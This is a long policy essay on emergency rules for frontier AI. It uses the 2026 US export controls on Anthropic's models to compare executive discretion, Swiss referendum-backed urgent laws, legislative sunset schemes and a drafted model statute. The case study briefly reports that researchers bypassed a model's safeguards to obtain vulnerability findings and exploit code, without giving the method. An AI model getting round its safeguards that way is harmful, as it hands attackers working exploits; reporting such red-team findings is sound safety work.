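On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose those partners together. Press accounts often count the 30 days back from the public release, which comes later.

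In the order, Trump cited only his general authority under the constitution and the laws, not a particular statute. Section 3(c) bars reading that part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

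At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement also covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

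The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department's export-control bureau uses to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia (15 CFR 744.22). The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (50 USC 4817(b)(1)). Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

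Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

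OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model series on the same day as the partial reprieve. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company explained that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" and did not want it to become the long-term default. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, treats that report as the moment when government approval became an established practice.

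| Measure | Legal basis | End date | Who could end it | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | President's general authority | None | The president, or Congress by passing a law | Questions from senators about the framework; the order gives nobody rights to enforce in court |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | None | The Commerce Secretary | Questions from House members, then a hearing after the controls had ended; a customer sued but dropped the case |
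| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None, only a request | None; OpenAI expected it to last weeks | Formally OpenAI, in practice the government | None before it ended |

### Posner and Vermeule on who should decide

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about counterterrorism, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give the best-known modern defence of the view that courts and legislators should defer to the executive during an emergency. They argue that a government that already uses its powers sensibly can gain more security only by giving up some liberty, so somebody has to decide how much. Judges and legislators can take months to examine the executive's choice in normal times, but in an emergency much of the evidence is secret, the facts change quickly and people may die because of a delay. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive will make mistakes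 under such pressure, but they see no reason to think that judges or legislators, who know less and move more slowly, would make fewer.

This claim is more modest than Häberlin's argument in the Swiss debate of 1948 that nobody can write rules for true emergencies. Posner and Vermeule can accept that such rules are possible. They need only show that the people enforcing them would not improve the executive's decisions enough to justify the delay.

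They also reject the common fear that emergency powers grow in every crisis and never shrink again. They point out that American governments lifted many wartime restrictions when the danger passed, and that the usual explanations for such growth do not show why power should move in only one direction.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule go further, claiming that law restrains a modern president much less than politics does. They argue that Congress responds late in a crisis, when the executive is already acting under broad older statutes, and usually grants most of what the president asks for. Their main examples are the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. In their view, the need for public support keeps presidents in check. Presidents whom the public distrusts achieve less, which gives them a reason to disclose evidence or let outsiders examine their decisions.

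### What executive discretion achieved

Neither book is about AI, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 fits their account well. Lutnick acted three days after the release, under a statute that was eight years old. Anthropic says it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. Congress could not have passed a law in those three days, and even the Swiss parliament would first have had to meet and agree on a text.

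The evidence was also hard to share. A precise description of how to get around a model's safeguards is useful to attackers, so a government that had to publish its reasons before acting might make the danger worse. Officials, unlike voters, can examine such a description in private.

The executive also had people who could test the repair. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. A court or a congressional committee would have had to borrow such experts, probably from the same department or the companies.

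The best argument for discretion is that the official who imposed a restriction can correct it fastest if it turns out to be a mistake. Lutnick relaxed the controls after 14 days and ended them after 18. He could lift them in stages, starting with organisations he trusted, because he needed nobody else's consent. The Swiss procedure is clumsier, since even an urgent act that voters have rejected stays in force until its year is up.

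The 18 days show less clearly whether the decision was a good one. When Anthropic gave the exploit task from the Amazon report to other models, every model it tested could do it, including its own small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the controls removed a widely used product over a risk that would have existed anyway. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and the government has not published its own assessment. The letter may have forced a useful repair in under three weeks, or officials may have overreacted and then corrected themselves. Posner and Vermeule could accept either account, since a mistake that lasts 18 days does less harm than one that lasts a year. But outsiders cannot tell which account is true, so they cannot say whether the government should do the same next time.

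An executive can also lift a restriction too soon. Fortune reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks before the letter, that its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, and that one of its founders met Lutnick during the talks. Any company in that position will press for a quick end to a restriction, whether or not the danger has passed. Nothing suggests that Lutnick gave way improperly in June, when he ended a doubtful restriction after 18 days. But a secretary under pressure could use the same freedom to end a necessary one.

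### Was it legal?

Critics doubted from the start that export law covered what Lutnick did, for reasons set out in the Harvard Law Review essay. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". But Fable 5's users send questions and get answers without seeing the source code or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

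The department would most likely reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this laboriously, yet the rule on deemed exports leaves out object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make an AI model's answers one.

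Three days after the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more generous in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority "plausible" though he found the facts murky. According to Small Wars Journal's summary in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his wider complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

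Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice requirements of the 2018 act, in a House of Representatives letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the department's letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do help review companies' applications for export licences.

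Defenders of the letter can reply that Congress wrote export law broadly to cover unforeseen threats. Posner and Vermeule would add that executives always stretch old statutes in a crisis, and that Congress can fix the law afterwards. That describes June 2026 accurately, but nobody has since settled whether the controls were legal. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, one of its law firms. The next letter could therefore rest on the same doubtful reading. The 2018 act also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual statutory rules on judicial review, so even a longer ban would have been hard to challenge.

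### One company gets an order, another a request

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters about chips bound for China, but never one as broad as this. The department did not explain why it had picked Anthropic. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the administration was already in a dispute with the company. In February and March, Trump and the Secretary of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later called the official record behind that separate decision "slim". This history makes the suspicion understandable but does not show why Lutnick acted in June.

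A senior administration official blamed the export controls on the way Anthropic responded to the reported vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). An emergency measure can also reasonably start with the product that prompted it, and OpenAI had to limit its own release two weeks later. The two companies were therefore treated more alike than it first seemed, although only Anthropic received a binding order.

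OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve releases by private companies. But Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path set out in the June order. After what happened to Anthropic, a sensible company will treat such a request as an instruction. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both concluded that the programme is voluntary in name only.

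Conner also describes, in an article for the Center, how an administration could abuse the power to choose trusted partners. It could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, so that only one party had the newest model. The example is hypothetical, but a government that selects partners in private would face few obstacles to doing this.

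Other critics doubt that the government has the expertise that the argument for discretion depends on. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complaining of "no hiring of experts" and an "almost vibes-based system". Rasser, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), adds that officials have no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies. These are good reasons to hire experts and write down a procedure, but they do little to show that a legislature or an electorate would judge a jailbreak better than the executive would.

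### The unpublished framework

The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the voluntary framework was due by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, but Conner wrote on 13 October that it was still unpublished, leaving it unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it.

The government has a fair argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, since developers who know the questions can train their models to pass, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry American officials most. But this does not justify hiding who makes a decision, how long it may take or how a company can contest it, because the government could publish all of that without disclosing the test questions.

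The secrecy also weakens the most important part of Posner and Vermeule's theory. They rely on public opinion to restrain the president, but the public cannot object to decisions it never hears about. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was impossible to hide because millions of people already used it, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter within four days. But if officials privately ask a company to hold back a model that the public has not seen, there may be no complaint and no letter for a journalist to find.

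### No fixed end and no outside approval

Many of these critics accept that the executive should be able to act first. On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These critics disagree with the administration mostly about what should happen after the first order.

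Even Swiss government ordinances must have a time limit, and longer urgent acts without a constitutional basis also need a popular vote. None of the American measures had a fixed end or needed anyone else's approval. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change their scope and left the rest in force "until further notice" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). If the talks had failed, the controls could have continued indefinitely. The four House members had asked what criteria and timetable he would use to lift the controls and who would decide, but they could not make them lapse.

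A Swiss deadline would not have affected the withdrawal of Fable 5 or the delay to GPT-5.6, since both ended within three weeks and the Swiss rule requires no vote on acts of a year or less. It would matter more for the measures that remained afterwards. The executive order has no end date, and none has been announced for Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which Lutnick cited when he relaxed the controls. If the order had been a Swiss urgent act without a constitutional basis, it would lapse on 2 June 2027 unless voters and cantons had approved it. A private understanding between a company and a government department is harder to end by deadline, because outsiders may not know its terms. For such a deadline to work for AI, a country would first have to require officials to publish their emergency restrictions in writing.

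## The case for a deadline and a popular vote

Supporters of sunset-and-ratify can accept most of what Posner and Vermeule say about the first weeks of an emergency. Somebody has to act before the facts are clear, and a state that asks its voters first will act too late. Supporters disagree with them about the months that follow. By then officials have had time to gather evidence and the public has had time to see what the rule does, so there is much less reason to leave the decision with whoever made it first.

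Under sunset-and-ratify, supporters of a rule must win a majority by a set date to keep it. An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents find a majority to repeal it, which is hard because legislators usually have other priorities. According to Sahlfeld, one aim of the Swiss reform of 1949 was that urgent laws should continue only if voters approved them afterwards. The deadline also gives a government a motive to publish its evidence. Lutnick had no such motive in June 2026, because his controls on Anthropic's models ran "until further notice" whether or not he explained them. But supporters of sound rules face the same burden, and critics of the design worry most about what happens when a sound rule lapses.

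Voters also get to judge a rule after seeing how it works in practice. Sahlfeld notes that the drawback is that they miss the public debate that normally comes before a law takes effect. For an AI rule, this trade-off may be worthwhile. On the day a legislature restricts large training runs, nobody knows how many runs the restriction will catch, whether there are enough qualified testers, or how long a test takes. Nine months later there are records of all this, though not of accidents that the rule prevented.

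Finally, the risk of defeat at the polls should push legislators towards a broad compromise. Sahlfeld expects the renewal ban to have the same effect. A governing party that needs only its own votes can pass a rule that suits its friends, including a favoured AI developer. If the rule must survive a popular vote within a year, the party will want the support of its rivals, who would otherwise lead the campaign against it.

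### Proposals for public votes on AI

A brief search turned up no proposal to hold a binding popular vote on an emergency AI rule after it takes effect, though several people have proposed related ideas.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued since 2023 for a nationwide vote in the United States that would advise Congress without binding it. In *A National Advisory Referendum on AI?*, Frazier (2024) suggests asking about matters close to daily life, such as work and personal data, with voting by post or online. He expects the campaign to teach voters about AI and the result to push a hesitant Congress to act. He also thinks the vote would stop Congress from passing unpopular laws that are hard to reverse. Congress has considered national advisory votes before, for instance on joining the League of Nations, and Frazier believes it has the constitutional power to hold one. However, his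 vote would come before any law was passed and would not bring any rule to an end.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which plex (2025) shared in *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The letter would give the public a say over an AI restriction, but if the public is divided or indifferent, the ban would continue, whereas a sunset-and-ratify rule might well end. The signatories evidently think wrongly lifting a restriction is more dangerous than wrongly keeping one.

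The political theorist Hélène Landemore's proposal is closer to the Swiss sequence of acting first and ratifying later. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from the summer of 2026, she proposed that AI companies use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could yield a draft set of global principles within months. Slower public deliberation would follow in citizens' assemblies in every country, ideally combined with referendums, and in a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. But no court could enforce the principles, and they would not expire if the assemblies never met.

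### A model statute

The draft below follows the Swiss mandatory track except where Swiss lawyers have found it weak. It assumes a country that already holds national referendums.

1. The legislature may declare an emergency AI rule urgent by a majority of all the members of each chamber, in a separate vote after it has debated the text.
2. The rule may require a licence or outside testing for training above a stated amount of computing power, halt the release of a model, or restrict its use. It may not deal with other subjects or order anything irreversible.
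3. The rule takes effect the day after its adoption. The government publishes the full text at once.
4. Within 30 days the government publishes its evidence of the danger. An independent reviewer who has seen the secret material states publicly whether the summary is fair. Six months after adoption, the government reports on how the rule has worked.
5. Voters decide on the rule between eight and ten months after its adoption, by a majority of those voting.
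6. If voters approve the rule, it runs until the end date in its text, which may be at most three years after adoption. Only an ordinary law can extend it.
7. If voters reject the rule, or no vote takes place in time, it lapses one year after adoption.
8. For two years after a rejection, or until the next general election if that comes first, neither the legislature nor the government may impose comparable burdens on the same groups by emergency rule or order. The exception is a serious new danger that the legislature did not foresee.
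9. Any amendment to the rule needs its own vote within a year. An amendment passed before the vote on the original rule must state what happens to it if voters reject that rule.
10. The courts decide disputes about these conditions within 30 days.

The first clause follows Switzerland in requiring a majority of all members. Basel-Stadt requires two thirds, which would stop more bad rules but would also let a third of the legislators block a necessary one during an emergency. The lower threshold seems enough because the public will vote on the rule within months.

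The reason for the ban on irreversible orders is that a vote held after a law takes effect is of little use if the law's effects cannot be undone. Sahlfeld mentions the view that parliament should not use urgent law to start projects with long-term effects, such as large solar plants. A plant built under an act that voters later rejected would still be standing after the act lapsed. Similarly, a government cannot restore a model that it has ordered a company to delete, although it can lift a halt to training.

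Keeping other subjects out is a harder choice. This clause would prevent a legislature from discouraging a no vote by tying a training halt to aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI. But the Bundesrat observes that parties find compromises more easily in a large package than in a short act on one subject. Under the model statute they could bargain only over the terms of the restriction itself, such as its threshold, its length and who does the testing, so some compromises would fail.

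Some Swiss campaigners wanted a much earlier vote. The Swiss Times' *Initiative for Public Participation in Urgent Laws Fails* (2023) reports that their Giacometti Initiative, which would have required a vote on urgent laws within 100 days, had no party support and collected 78,125 of the 100,000 signatures it needed. After 100 days, voters would have little experience of an AI rule to judge it by. A vote in the ninth or tenth month would give them more, and a rejected rule would stay in force for only two to four months after the vote. But the legislature would have less time to prepare a replacement.

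The timetable has two weak points. For the vote of 13 June 2021, the Bundesrat had to finish its booklet for voters by 5 March, more than three months earlier. On a similar schedule, a report published six months after adoption would come too late for the booklet, and the government would have to send it separately or publish it online. Lawsuits could also delay the official result until after the deadline. Schmid and Herzog explain that Swiss law then allows the government or parliament to keep an urgent act provisionally in force, but only if the result is unmistakably clear. Another country would need a similar provision.

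Swiss law has no equivalent of the last clause at the federal level, but cantonal parliaments must be able to defend a declaration of urgency before the Federal Supreme Court. Schmid and Herzog cite a 2021 case from the canton of Zurich. Review by judges can therefore coexist with referendums. Judges would find it harder to assess the danger from a new AI model than to check a date or a majority, and would probably defer to the government's assessment.

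Drafters could end an emergency AI rule with an adapted version of the final article in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's template. That article declares the act urgent, submits it to a vote of the people and the cantons, and gives the first and last day of its validity. Anyone who read the end of the rule would see that it was temporary and that a vote was due.

### A training halt from adoption to ballot

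On Monday 1 March 2027 a legislature adopts an urgent law that halts every training run above 10²⁷ computing operations (an invented threshold) unless outside experts test the model during the run. The law takes effect on 2 March and is set to expire on 31 December 2029. The government publishes its evidence by the end of March. On 1 September it reports how many runs the law has stopped, how many have resumed after testing, and how long the tests took. The popular vote takes place on Sunday 28 November, almost nine months after adoption.

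If 57 per cent vote yes, the halt continues until the end of 2029. If the legislature wants testing to continue after that, it has about two years to pass an ordinary law, roughly the time Sahlfeld allows for the ordinary Swiss procedure. If it does nothing, developers may train untested models of any size from 1 January 2030.

If 52 per cent vote no, the halt still binds developers for another 94 days, until it lapses on 1 March 2028. The legislature can start work on an ordinary law the day after the vote, but at the Swiss pace that law would be ready only long after the halt ended. It can also adopt a different emergency rule, such as compulsory tests before release, which the eighth clause would probably allow.

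An amendment complicates both outcomes. In October 2027, researchers find a training method that achieves the same results with a tenth of the computing power. On 20 October the legislature passes an urgent amendment that lowers the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and forbids the release of any model, large or small, that outside experts have not tested. On 28 November voters still decide only on the text of 1 March, just as Swiss voters decided on an outdated Covid-19 Act in June 2021. They vote on the amendment separately on 25 June 2028.

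| Provision | After a yes on 28 November 2027 | After a no on 28 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing above 10²⁷ operations | In force until 31 December 2029 | Lapses on 1 March 2028 |
| Lower threshold of 10²⁶ | Lapses on 20 October 2028 unless voters approve it in June; the threshold then returns to 10²⁷ | Lapses on 1 March 2028 |
| No release without testing | Lapses on 20 October 2028 unless voters approve it in June | Lapses on 20 October 2028 unless voters approve it in June |

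The lower threshold cannot outlive the original law because it only changes a number in it. The release rule can, if the amendment says so and includes the definitions the rule needs, as in the Bundesrat's "phoenix clause". Sahlfeld defends this, arguing that treating new measures as rejected would widen the question after the fact, since opponents could not have discussed those measures while collecting signatures against the original law. They can still fight the new measures in a separate vote. But many people who voted no in November would have wanted to end compulsory testing altogether, and testing before release would still be compulsory. The Bundesrat concedes that people could see such a result as a way around the vote.

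A country could prevent the problem by forbidding amendments until the vote. The Bundesrat rejects this idea because parliament could then no longer respond to a changing crisis and would have to hope that the government issued an ordinance. The same objection applies to AI, perhaps with more force, because a threshold that nobody could change for nine months might be useless by the time of the ballot.

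Schmid and Herzog think the retroactive referendum suits a single, manageable event better than a long and wide-ranging crisis. This is a serious problem for AI rules. The example contains only one amendment, yet it needs two national votes in seven months. If the legislature had to adjust the rule every four months, voters would face three ballots a year, each on a text that might already be out of date. The model statute therefore works best for a narrow restriction with few technical details, and a whole system of AI regulation should go through the ordinary procedure.

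### Avoiding the vote with short laws

Swiss urgent acts that last a year or less need no popular vote, so a legislature under the same rule could avoid a vote by passing a series of short acts. For example, it could pass an eleven-month training halt, pass it again in January 2028, and pass it a third time at the end of that year. Developers would then be subject to the halt for 33 months without a popular vote.

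Most Swiss scholars accept such renewals, but Sahlfeld would restrict them. She endorses two remedies. One is a referendum once the total duration exceeds a year. The other, which she takes from the constitutional commentator Pierre Tschannen, is to send every renewal through the ordinary legislative procedure. The referendum seems better suited to AI, because an ordinary law might take two years, and the halt would lapse in the meantime even if most people wanted to keep it.

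A legislature can also pass a longer act, repeal it shortly before the vote and start again. This has never happened in Switzerland, and commentators disagree about whether the renewal ban would apply. Sahlfeld adds that scholars have not settled whether a parliament could even re-enact an act as an ordinary law if it had deliberately kept the act under a year to escape the vote. But if renewal were banned after every early repeal, a legislature that lifted a halt after four months because the danger seemed to have passed could not restore it if the danger returned. It would therefore have a reason to keep restrictions longer than necessary.

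One more clause would deal with both manoeuvres:

> If an emergency rule or government order with comparable effect was in force on any day in the previous three years, that day counts towards the one-year limit. After 365 such days, no comparable rule or order may apply unless voters have approved it.

Under this clause, an eleven-month halt would leave about 30 days of the allowance. A legislature that wanted to keep the halt for longer would have to call the vote while the first act was still in force. If it lifted the halt after four months, it would have about eight months left. Government orders also count toward the allowance, so an executive and a legislature could not get around the limit by taking turns. Lutnick's controls of June 2026 would have used 18 days.

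People would still argue over whether two rules have comparable effect, and a determined government could get around the clause by halting training one year and the sale of advanced chips the next. The clause would do little unless a developer or citizen could ask a court to enforce it.

### Is a vote that nearly always passes a check?

Swiss voters had approved all but one of 21 urgent measures by June 2023. A sceptic can reasonably say that such a vote restrains nobody and merely makes emergency law look more democratic. It might even do harm, because a government that has won 60 per cent of the vote can tell critics of an AI rule that the public supports it, although most voters may only have accepted what was already in force. For this reason, Sahlfeld reports, people dispute whether the 1949 reform has had its intended effect.

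Sahlfeld's account of how the renewal ban works could explain the high approval rate. If legislators fear a defeat, they will drop divisive proposals or change them until they can win, and voters will then approve nearly everything that reaches them. But voters would also approve nearly everything if they never looked closely at urgent laws, so the approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Sahlfeld gives no data for her view, only a prediction of how legislators will behave.

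The number of urgent laws is also weak evidence that the popular vote restrains parliament. Parliament passed far fewer a year around the turn of the century than between the two world wars, but it also passed few in the 1940s, before citizens could vote on them, because the government was ruling by decree.

The length of urgent laws would be more informative. Swiss acts that last a year or less are exempt from the vote, so legislators who feared it would pass unusually many acts that end just before the limit. Legislators who expected automatic approval would have less reason to do so. Sahlfeld remarks that the only recent urgent acts without a constitutional basis known to her lasted less than a year. This hints at such avoidance, but it may also be chance, or the problems may have been brief. A researcher would have to list every urgent act since 1949 with its intended length, then check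 whether the short ones ended for good or were later passed again. The prospect of a vote has made emergency law shorter if they ended for good, but has only taught parliament to avoid voters if they came back.

Comparing drafts would be another way to test whether the prospect of a popular vote produces compromise. If it does, bills that face a vote should change more between the first draft and the final text than similar bills that do not, and should win over more opposition members. Researchers would also need to examine what changed, because broad agreement is not always a good sign. The largest AI developers, for example, might offer to stay out of the campaign in return for a threshold just above their own next models, and the resulting law would pass easily but protect nobody.

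It would also help to know whether voters can tell a good emergency rule from a bad one, since legislators have little to fear from a popular vote if voters cannot. An experiment could describe the same training halt to several random groups, telling some that it was already in force and others that it was only a proposal. Half of each group would read a version with an obvious defect, such as an exemption for one favoured company. If support fell sharply for the defective version even among people who thought it was in force, legislators would have good reason to fix such defects before a vote. If support hardly changed, the sceptics would be right about the popular vote. The deadline could still end rules that no government thought worth campaigning for, but a legislature could set a deadline without a popular vote.

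## The case for expiry with renewal by the legislature

Legislatures that put an end date on an emergency law usually decide themselves whether to renew it. Supporters of this design agree with the Swiss that emergency rules should lapse unless renewed, but they would leave that decision to elected representatives. Representatives can meet within days, read secret evidence, and fix a rule that has turned out badly, whereas voters can only accept or reject it. The worry is that representatives will renew rules out of habit. Congress and the British Parliament have reviewed several emergency powers since 2001, with mixed results.

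### Ackerman's rising majorities

The American law professor Bruce Ackerman designed the best-known scheme of this kind, for use after terrorist attacks. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he accepts that after a major attack a government must act visibly and may have to detain suspects on little evidence. He expects the state to survive such attacks, but worries that politicians will calm the panic with measures that permanently damage civil liberties.

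Under his scheme, the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session and for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then ends unless a majority of the legislature approves it for two or three months. Extending it further requires a 60 per cent vote for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent for every later two-month extension.

Suppose a government halts large AI training runs on 1 March 2027, after an accident. The legislature has one chamber of 100 members and is in session. If the percentages count all members and the first approval lasts two months, the halt needs these votes:

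| Vote due by | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | 51 | 50 |
| 8 May 2027 | 60 | 41 |
| 8 July 2027 | 70 | 31 |
| 8 September 2027, then every two months | 80 | 21 |

With 65 steady supporters, the halt would end on 8 July, a little over four months after it began. With 75, it would last until 8 September. To last a year, it would have to pass six votes, the last three with at least 80 members in favour. Under the model statute with a popular vote, the same halt would need one vote in each chamber and one by the public.

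Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to change how politicians behave. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. The majority party cannot easily campaign as the country's saviour if the emergency depends on its rivals' consent. Legislators who doubt the measures can vote for them at first, when a protest vote would achieve nothing, and withdraw support later without looking weak. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends even though legislators vote 79 to 21 in favour of extending it.

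The scheme also gives the minority access to secret information. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the oversight committees, and the majority would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. The executive would have to hand over all documents immediately, and the committees would report to their colleagues before each renewal, in secret session if necessary. This would suit AI well. In June 2026, nobody outside the administration and a few companies could judge whether the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards justified withdrawing it. An opposition-led committee with the documents could have told the rest of Congress whether the danger was real without publishing the method.

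Ackerman's scheme has a counterpart to the Swiss ban on renewal. Once an emergency has lapsed, the majority needed to declare a new one starts at the level last required, then falls on the same timetable. If the training halt failed on 8 September because it fell short of 80 votes, a new one would need 80 at first, 70 after two months, 60 after four and a simple majority after six. Nobody would have to decide whether the second halt resembled the first, a question on which Swiss lawyers disagree.

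The thresholds are less clearly suited to AI. Ackerman assumes that the need for emergency powers fades between attacks, which would justify requiring more support as time passes. The danger from frontier AI could just as well grow from month to month as developers train stronger models. He also set the bar high because the government would be holding people without the usual evidence, and delaying a company's training run is a much smaller wrong. At the 80 per cent stage, developers would need only 21 allies in a 100-member legislature to end a halt that the other 79 supported. Defenders of the scheme can answer that a legislature with 79 votes for a halt should have no trouble passing an ordinary law, which is true if it starts early enough. A country that copied the scheme for AI might still prefer to stop the increase at 60 per cent.

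### What an end date does to information and bargaining

Ackerman defends expiry mainly as a protection for liberty. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) gives more general reasons for putting an end date on a statute. One is that an end date lets a legislature decide in stages, which is useful when it does not yet understand a risk.

In an invented example, a rule on AI training does 10 units of good a year if a suspected danger is real and 8 units of harm if it is not, and legislators think the danger is 60 per cent likely to be real. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8 units a year, so a permanent rule that nobody repeals is worth 8.4 units over three years. If the rule instead expires after one year, and by then everybody knows whether the danger is real, the legislature can renew it only if it is needed. The first year is still worth 2.8 units, but each later year is worth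 0.6 × 10, or 6, which brings the total to 14.8. Even if the legislature failed to renew a needed rule half of the time, the total would be 8.8, slightly more than for the permanent rule.

The calculation assumes that one year is enough to learn whether the danger is real, and that letting the rule lapse loses only the good it would have done. Either assumption could be wrong for AI. If a year of testing finds nothing alarming, the danger may not exist, or the tests may have missed it.

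An end date also shifts the burden of persuasion to a law's supporters. In the United States, they need the House, the Senate and the president to extend a temporary statute, just as opponents normally need all three to repeal a permanent one. Each of the three can therefore demand something in return for consent. An agency that wants to keep its powers has to bring Congress evidence that they work, and companies that want to keep a law they benefit from have to do the same. Gersen's case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Insurers who want such a law extended have a reason to tell Congress what they know about the market.

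Kysar (2011) rejects much of this, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility and that permanent laws are usually preferable. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too widely. The distinction seems right, because legislators learn little from watching a tax break for another year, while its beneficiaries have a reason to lobby at every renewal. An emergency AI rule would also attract lobbyists, but legislators would have far more to learn about it.

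Whether a temporary rule survives may also have little to do with its quality. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that the outcome depends on the permanent policy that returns if the rule lapses, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. A senator who dreads its return will renew even a poor rule, while one who finds it tolerable can hold out for changes. When an emergency AI rule lapses, developers are normally free again to do what it restricted. Legislators who trust the developers would therefore have more bargaining power over renewal.

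### American surveillance law

Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism. The House approved it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005.

The first deadline led to a serious dispute. In December 2005 supporters of renewal won 52 votes to 47 in the Senate, short of the 60 they needed to end debate, and Congress had to pass two short extensions. In March 2006 the Senate voted 89 to 10 for a revised version that made 14 of the 16 sections permanent but added safeguards, including audits by the Justice Department's inspector general. The first audits, published a year later, found that the FBI had misused one of its powers to demand records. Congress had obtained useful information in exchange for renewal, much as Gersen would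 expect, but by then most of the sections no longer had a deadline.

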